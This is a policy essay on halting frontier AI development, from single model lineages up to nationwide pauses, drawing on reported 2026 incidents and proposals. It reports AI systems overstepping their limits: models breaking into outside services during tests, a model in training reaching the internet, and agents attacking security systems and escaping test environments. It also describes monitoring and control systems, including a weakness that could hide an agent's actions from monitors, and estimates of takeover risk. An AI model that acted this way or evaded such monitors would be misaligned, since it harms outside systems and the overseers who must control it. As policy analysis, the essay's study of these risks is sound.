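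Humans still direct the research, and most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. Humans may therefore notice when a model's contribution would introduce a fault into its successor, though this becomes less likely as they hand over more of the work. METR found some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would risk showing other developers how to go faster. He has a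 point, although he acknowledged that the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A company meets it if its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic was more cautious in the filing for its share listing, which said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's figures are consistent with either view, since the central estimate is about two and the range starts at 1.3.

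When new models arrive faster, a developer has less time to find a fault in one before it helps to make another. If testing takes as long as it did a year ago and new models arrive twice as often, more of them will inherit a fault that nobody has found yet. A faster pace doesn't in itself mean that the models are dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

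### A fresh model with the same fault

A new model can learn to cheat without inheriting anything from a halted lineage if its training method rewards getting past tests by any means that work. A developer that reuses such a method faces this risk even if it deletes the old model and its descendants, discards the answers, replaces the code they wrote, and pretrains the new model from scratch.

The break-ins around cybersecurity tests in 2026 show that similar trouble can arise in separately developed models. One faulty ancestor seems unlikely to explain the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies use broadly similar training methods, which might have encouraged similar behaviour. But the incidents don't show that training was the cause, because badly isolated tests could also explain much of the behaviour, and so could the fact that people had asked these systems to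 practise hacking.

A developer could test whether the training method causes the fault by using it to train several small models from different starting weights. If the fault keeps appearing, deleting a lineage will do little good until the method changes. If it never appears, the method could still be the cause, since some faults may emerge only in larger models. The developer needs to run this test before it spends months on a replacement.

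Halting a lineage stops every model in the family as a thorough halt stops a single model, and it also keeps their fault from carrying over to successors. Copies and derived models outside the developer's control remain a danger. The same developer can still introduce a new fault, or repeat the old one by using the same method. As with halting a single model, competitors can continue and the pressure to catch up remains.

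The developer of a closed model would do most of the work of halting its lineage, because it knows which weights, data and code it reused. It would also need help from cloud partners and from customers with fine-tuned versions. A rival may have trained its own model on the closed model's outputs, perhaps without permission, and would have to admit this before anyone could ask it to stop.

Nobody can recall open weights, so each person or company that holds a derived model has to act. Some may not know which model theirs came from, particularly if they downloaded a version of a version. Hugging Face could remove the listed descendants and warn the people who uploaded them, but it couldn't delete the copies on their computers. Governments would find these holders no easier to trace than people running the original model. A small company that had built its product on the model might reasonably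 ask for proof that its version had the fault, and somebody would then have to test that version.

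## Halting one developer's training program

A developer that distrusts its own training method has to stop its whole training program. The program's parts run side by side on different models, so halting one does not stop the others.

### The parts of a training program

Pretraining produces base models, so a company that halts it gets no new ones, but it can keep improving those it already has through reinforcement learning (RL). RL is riskier than pretraining in one respect. During RL, the model writes and runs code and uses software tools, often before it has learned to respect limits, so it can cause harm outside the company before training ends.

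Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. In The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei describes a process that includes internal tests and outside audits, often with groups in the United States and Britain. Some of these tests are themselves dangerous, as the break-ins of 2026 showed, but a company that stopped all testing could not find out whether it was safe to start again.

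Small experiments get the least attention from outsiders. Researchers try an idea at modest scale, and if it works they build it into a large run. OpenAI describes a process that includes designing an improvement, writing tests for it, trying it at scale and adding it to a core training run. Halting only the core run would still let researchers do all the earlier steps.

A company can also stop using a model internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model that had behaved in unwanted ways, then restored limited access after adding safeguards.

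Release is the last stage, and delaying it does not affect training. Companies were delaying releases long before 2026. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. In February 2025 he delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after his safety team warned that people might use it to make biological weapons. Anthropic released the model after almost a week of tests persuaded the team that it was less capable than they had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg. The company also held back Mythos from February to June 2026 (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

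A developer can continue much of its work while one training run is paused, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. In mid-August its largest planned RL run was on hold, yet its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting, according to Fortune (2026). The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra six days later. It had trained Astra in a different run, its largest until then, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The paused run was meant for later versions, so OpenAI could prepare Astra for sale in the meantime. OpenAI openly said what it had stopped and what it had not, but anyone who read only that it had "paused training" would not have known that other work continued.

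### The pauses of 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In September, another OpenAI model, still in training, used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot over the internet. Anthropic's summer pause came after its own models broke into systems during tests. Amodei said no incident prompted the company to delay pretraining later.

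OpenAI described its summer halts in two posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic paused the riskier RL environments, the tasks and software a model practises in.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Restart condition |
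|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL pause, summer | The July break-in, and early signs that Astra had dangerous hacking ability | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Existing products; research jobs that passed individual checks | Two weeks | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The same | One large run for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs, evaluations, preparation of Astra's release | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements in place |
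| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Existing products; security tests of the training systems | 11 days by OpenAI's count, to October 1 | Confidence in additional safeguards; models then trained without internet access |
| Anthropic's RL pause, summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | RL in higher-risk environments; outside hacking evaluations | RL in other environments | Several weeks | Unclear |
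| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident; a decision to meet a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | Existing products; smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic's own satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could resume, and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Some of Astra's training and testing met the stricter requirements, but many other Astra jobs had to wait. This may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

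The start date of the September pause is less certain. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The statement, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, confirms that RL training and internal use resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on September 20, the day of the incident. But The Insider, citing NBC News, reports that the decision to stop training came hours after a disclosure OpenAI made on a Friday, which would have been September 25. The broad halt may therefore have lasted closer to six days, with only the run involved in the incident stopped before that.

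OpenAI's models now train on stored copies of web pages. The computers remain physically connected because the work still needs some network connections (Exame, *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet*, 2026). OpenAI intends to keep blocking internet access until it judges its safeguards adequate.

In every case where the restart condition is known, the company decided for itself whether it had met the condition. OpenAI's decision to restart its largest run in August looks questionable in hindsight. After the July break-in, it had cut back the connections through which a model might reach the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. When it later had teams of AI agents attack these services, they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.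 OpenAI therefore seems to have restarted the run with vulnerabilities it hadn't searched for thoroughly enough.

An outside check before training restarted might have helped. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs.

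Outsiders have even less evidence about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and nobody will see the day pretraining starts. The one piece of indirect evidence is Anthropic's October 26 filing for its share listing, in which the company already said that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that the company moved something.

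### Who can order a halt

At OpenAI, one AI model now monitors another during training and can order the initial stop through a central system called Control Room. According to The Insider, every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Control Room stops a job by refusing that permission. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop until it recovers.

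In August OpenAI had relied more on people. Its most serious alerts went to the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they confirmed within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On September 20 the monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame, because an automatic stop staff expected never happened and nobody was sure what was happening.

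Stopping one job loses some computing time, but stopping a training program for weeks is a decision for senior managers, and usually for the chief executive, as it was when Amodei delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A board of directors can overrule the chief executive or appoint a new one.

Money is the most obvious obstacle to an order to halt training. When Amodei delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, and he later called the decision painful. OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought great cost and delays, and it estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Researchers also have reason to want a run restarted, since some may have spent months on an idea that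 only a large run can test.

The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 tested whether a board could prevail over the people who ran an AI company. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to put its mission ahead of investors' profits. On November 17 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied much of the computing, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director who had backed the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

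The board had not tried to halt training. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But a board that did try to halt training would face the same difficulty. The directors could legally remove Altman, but the employees and Microsoft had most of what was needed to rebuild the training program elsewhere. If the staff had left, OpenAI might have stopped training new models, but mostly the same people could have continued the work at Microsoft.

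A better explanation might have changed the outcome, since the directors gave employees no evidence to examine. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed specific incidents that the company could describe. The pauses were also short and threatened nobody's job, so they don't show how staff would react to an order to stop for a year.

Several people at the centre of the dispute left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led safety work, left in May, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left in September, according to Monitor's *Pretresi v OpenAI*. Murati said she wanted time for her own exploration, and the departures don't by themselves show that the dispute drove anyone out. Also in May, OpenAI set up a board safety committee that included Altman (ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*), so he would help oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September.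 The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and oversees the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient.

### What company policies say about pausing

Safety policies used to deal mainly with model releases. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability. It did not decide whether either company should train such a model. As late as May 2026, the risk assessments in OpenAI's governance framework applied to models it had released and, in some cases, models it used internally.

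Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also set conditions for release. The version in force in early 2025 required stronger security and filters for dangerous answers if a model could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't provide these at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. The company had also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

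Version 3 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, made that pledge conditional. If Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Without such a lead, it no longer promises to pause.

One argument for this condition is that if several companies have equally dangerous models, a pause by one of them removes only part of the danger. But the condition makes the promise to pause weakest when the race is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic must also judge its lead without seeing what rivals have yet to release. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom require a long pause. Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires, and its pretraining delay may be an example.

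In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule, which called for a safety case before frontier RL training goes ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea earlier, so the developer must show that it can safely train the model inside its research systems, whatever it later decides about release.

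Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each run's safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The company should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's outputs went, such as into another model's training data, so that it could undo their effects.

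Normally, an employee who is worried about a training run must convince a superior to stop it. Because OpenAI's proposal gives every reviewer a veto, the people who want the run would have to convince all of them, regardless of the company's lead over its rivals. The reviewers would all still work for OpenAI, though, and its revenue would matter to each of them.

OpenAI has since built part of this into its systems. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case in Control Room. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release.

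### Whether to halt alone

A developer that halts its training program can remove the danger posed by its unreleased models without waiting for anyone else. The incidents at OpenAI in July and September both began inside the company's research systems, which its rivals did not control.

How much danger a halt removes depends on which part of the program stops. Anthropic's delay of pretraining postpones one new base model by some weeks, but its staff can still train and use the unreleased models they already have. To remove the danger from those models, the company would also have to stop reinforcement learning and internal deployment, at least where the models can run code or use tools.

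A halt also frees people and computers for safety work. UNN reports that, according to Amodei, the pretraining delay let Anthropic move more staff to safety and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That is a substantial result if most of the vulnerabilities were serious, but the number alone doesn't show whether they were.

One reply is that a complete halt would also stop some safety research, because researchers need capable models to study. OpenAI's decision to move safety research to its secure systems first suggests that this constraint is real. But researchers can learn a lot from models that already exist, and a company can exempt safety research from the halt, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait.

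OpenAI's experience gives mixed evidence on whether a pause makes the next model safer. In a test the company based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. But OpenAI both designed the test and trained Astra, and some of the improvement came from safety research that began long before the pause. Within weeks of Astra's release, OpenAI had to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour.

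The main argument against halting alone is that rivals would continue. If a company stopped for a year, others could build the models it was afraid to build, perhaps with less care. Amodei rejects a general pause for a similar reason, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

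One developer's halt can reduce the total risk even if its rivals keep going. If five companies each risk losing control of a model and one stops, the total risk falls unless the other four speed up or take more chances as a result. The halt may also give rivals a reason to follow, provided that the company publishes what alarmed it. After its September pause, OpenAI disclosed how its agents had escaped from test environments and reported the software flaws to the people who could fix them. Other developers could check their own systems for the same problems. Anthropic's delay gives competitors less to act on because no incident prompted it.

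A careful developer may also lose influence by stopping. Companies at the frontier help write common standards, and governments ask their advice. If only less careful companies remain at the frontier, they will have more say over the rules. However, a company could use this argument to justify never stopping, because it will always have some influence to protect. A lead is useful for safety only if the company is willing to give up part of it at some point.

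The fear that a short halt would ruin a developer looks exaggerated. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos, according to Tech Trenches. The company still completed the largest initial public offering on record that November, raising $81 billion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week pretraining delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise, but investors clearly didn't see it as a disaster. A halt of a year or more would be much harder to withstand, and the objection about rivals is much stronger in that case.

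### The dangers that end and remain

If a developer stops its whole training program, it won't produce new models that develop new faults or inherit old ones. Both risks return when training resumes, unless the developer has found and fixed the causes by then. A halt on pretraining alone does much less, because reinforcement learning can give an existing base model new abilities and new faults.

After one developer halts training, its models already in use can still cause harm, and so can copies of their weights held by others. To end the first danger, the developer would also have to withdraw its products. Domestic and foreign rivals keep training, so competitive pressure continues. It is strongest on the company that has stopped, whose managers can see how far the others have advanced each time they discuss whether to restart.

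## Halting a whole industry in one country

If every developer in a country stops at the same time, none falls behind a domestic competitor, so a long halt is easier to bear than for one company stopping alone. The developers could agree to stop, or a government could order it.

### An agreement among developers

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early design for an agreement among AI developers to pause together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work. They would study the capability, add safeguards and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. In the weakest version, only public pressure would hold companies to the scheme. In stronger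 versions, they would sign an agreement, share a single auditor or be legally required to take part.

Developers have since adopted the testing but not the joint pause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. No company had to act if another raised an alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, but each was reacting mainly to break-ins by its own models. Both kept releasing frontier models after Amodei called for slower progress in September, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

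A joint pause needs a trigger that all the companies accept. OpenAI suggested one in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30, 2026, the same day as Amodei's second essay. The post calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI wants a series of capability thresholds, and a developer that reached one would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether the developer could reliably monitor its model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

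OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity. Suppose a model reads a text of *N* words and, before each one, estimates how likely every possible next word is. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words each time. Better models score lower. Real models predict tokens, which are often pieces of words, so companies that split text differently would have to convert their scores before comparing them.

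Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because it is a single number that usually falls steadily as base models improve. OpenAI calls it its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit (2026). But every company would have to use the same test text, and that text could not have been in any of their models' training data. Reinforcement learning could also make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay on the permitted side of a perplexity threshold while its model became more dangerous. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, and the trigger would probably have to depend heavily on them.

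The companies would also need to check on one another. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Anthropic has argued that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that companies would have an enormous incentive to cheat (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). Cheating would be harder inside one country, where auditors can visit the data centres and employees can report their employers to the authorities.

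The single auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe could warn every company that a model had failed without revealing how the model worked. Anthropic and OpenAI have made a start by promising to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with less access than an employee could miss a training run that many employees knew about.

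Companies that stay out of an agreement, or leave it, are harder to deal with. The closest thing the United States has to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor reported that a model was unsafe, no one would have the power under the accord to make its developer stop training it, and companies that didn't sign have made no commitments under it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord, but according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic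 προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

AI companies could break the law by agreeing to stop, even if they all wanted to. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when rivals agree to produce less. Safety may not be an accepted defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices led to unsafe work, and the court rejected that argument. Regulators also have reason to distrust agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would have reduced pollution. If AI developers jointly denied chips or cloud computing to a company that refused to pause, that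 company could sue them for an illegal boycott.

This may be why Anthropic asked in August 2026 for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Developers can legally share many safety findings and lobby the government together for a rule binding them all. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular agreement, although its answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act gives companies some protection if the government sponsors their agreement for national defence. A new exemption from Congress would give clearer protection. These routes to an agreement all involve the government, so it might be simpler for the government to impose the halt itself.

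### Power over release and power over training

A government that can keep a model off the market can't necessarily stop a company from training it or using it internally. OpenAI's incidents in July and September began inside its research systems, so a release ban would not have prevented them. Such a ban does make training less attractive, because the company can't earn back the cost from customers. But a company that expected the ban to end, or wanted the model for its own research, might well keep training.

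The European Union has the strongest power over releases. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act mostly does not cover research and development done before a model reaches the market, and it gives the Commission no explicit power to order an end to a training run. Most frontier training also takes place outside the EU. The Commission therefore has influence mainly because developers earn money from European customers. A company might change how it trains a model to keep that income, or it might decide not to release the model in Europe.

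Italy showed in 2023 how quickly a regulator can close a national market to one AI company. On March 30 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, objecting that the company had no proper legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. These objections had little to do with how dangerous the models were. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on April 28 after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Meanwhile ChatGPT kept running in other countries, and OpenAI kept developing its models. People in Italy could also get round the block with software that disguised their location.

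American states have regulated frontier AI mainly through disclosure requirements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill its legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes both laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation. Officials can punish a company for failing to report under these laws, but they can't order it to stop training on the basis of what it reports.

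Amodei used to argue that transparency should come first, because it would give lawmakers the evidence to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls this approach "dangerously naive" because Amodei himself expected very powerful AI within a year or two and governments move slowly. Disclosure can also become a formality. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its real decisions.

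In June 2026, the federal government blocked the release of Claude Fable 5 using export controls, which were meant for something else. The order restricted who could use the model but left Anthropic free to keep training others. In *AI #173*, written during the suspension, thezvi argued that Anthropic couldn't meet the government's condition for lifting the ban, which was to "fix" the jailbreak. He reasoned that a model skilled at writing secure code must also be skilled at finding insecure code. The government later accepted a filter and promises of closer cooperation. An agency that regularly blocked models would need to set conditions that developers could meet, or its temporary bans could become permanent by accident.

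### Proposals that would reach training

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate halt, but their letter led others to ask what the United States could do by itself.

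A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* answered with four options. The first is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this pause with almost no preparation. That may be true of the practical steps, but officials would still need legal authority, and a company could challenge a hasty order in court.

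The pause would have some gaps. Companies could stockpile training data for later, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A company might pay an outside firm to produce training data with the company's own models and count this as serving a customer. To prevent that, the AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors inside each company would check how it used its computers.

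The second option would slow development instead of stopping it. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, since many projects are both. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to make its models more capable would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid leaking them.

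Under the third option, companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. That wait is far longer than Anthropic's 14 days or the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, which would reverse the effect of a release ban.

The fourth option is a legal limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's planned work would lead to a catastrophe, and the company would have to slow down or change its methods if the estimate was too high. In an example from the AI Futures Project, going at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation reduces this to about 40%. With three frontier companies, that works out to a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, at which the combined risk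 would reach 40% in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. American aviation rules permit at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The estimates for AI would also be far less reliable, because assessors have no data on past takeovers comparable to the crash records that engineers use.

Amodei's proposals have moved from restricting release towards restricting training. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and compared the system to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. Even this proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering,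 according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

By November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use too. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally. Officials could then block either step under clear procedures, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under his fifth principle, regulators could halt the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

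Amodei rejects a general pause, but this principle could produce something close to one. If no developer had adequate safeguards at a certain level of capability, regulators would have to stop each developer when it reached that level, though those further behind could continue until then.

To block a training run in advance, an agency would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It could look at the planned computing power, the results of smaller experiments and the behaviour of the company's earlier models. None of these would reliably reveal a new ability that appeared only at full scale. The agency would probably also need to require tests during training and have the power to stop a run before it finished.

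In the US Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The ban would forbid a result, AI too powerful for humans to control, so officials would have to decide how close to that result a company could safely come.

The president is the immediate obstacle to all of this. In late September 2026 Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI (CBS News; Associated Press). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook in Congress to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override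 him. States can act in the meantime unless Congress overrides their laws. Amodei opposes such an override, and wants a federal law to be a floor that states can build on (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A state could try to ban frontier training within its borders, but a developer could move the work to a data centre in the next state.

### The case against a national halt

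The most common objection is that China would overtake the United States. Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules, and Amodei's main reason for rejecting a general pause is similar.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and stop people in China from using foreign data centres remotely. These replies are fairly convincing for a halt of a few months, but less so for a longer one, since Chinese companies also do original research and would have more time to find other sources of chips. A government could shorten the halt if China sped up, or extend it if China adopted similar rules, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its risk limit.

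Critics also say that strict rules protect the leading companies. Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. David Sacks mocked Amodei's ideas as a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their long queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

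In judging a halt, the design of the rule matters more than a general dislike of regulation. If all training stopped at once, today's leading companies could keep selling the best models without the risk of a newcomer surpassing them. A capability threshold would be better for newcomers, because they could keep training until they caught up. A government could also use its powers to favour particular companies. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while limits on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company. Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes the risk of such punishment more than theoretical.

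A halt would also delay whatever good the next models might do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. For patients like his father, a year's delay in medical research could be fatal. This harm is serious, and it grows with the length of the halt.

But a halt on training wouldn't take away the models that researchers already use. Under the AI Futures Project's first option, developers would have more computing power for customers than before, so scientists might get more use out of existing models. Drugs also spend a long time in trials and review, usually seven to eight years by Amodei's estimate. He expects a flood of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm regulators unless they change their procedures. Faster approval could make up for some of the time lost to a pause in training, though it wouldn't help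 with a treatment that only a better model could discover.

### Dangers that remain, and developers who leave

If a country stopped all frontier training and enforced the halt, its developers could not produce new models with fresh or inherited faults. Competition between domestic companies would ease because their rivals would no longer be training comparable models, but it wouldn't disappear. Each company would want to restart from the best position and could spend the halt collecting data and planning experiments. A ban on releases alone would leave most of these dangers in place inside the companies.

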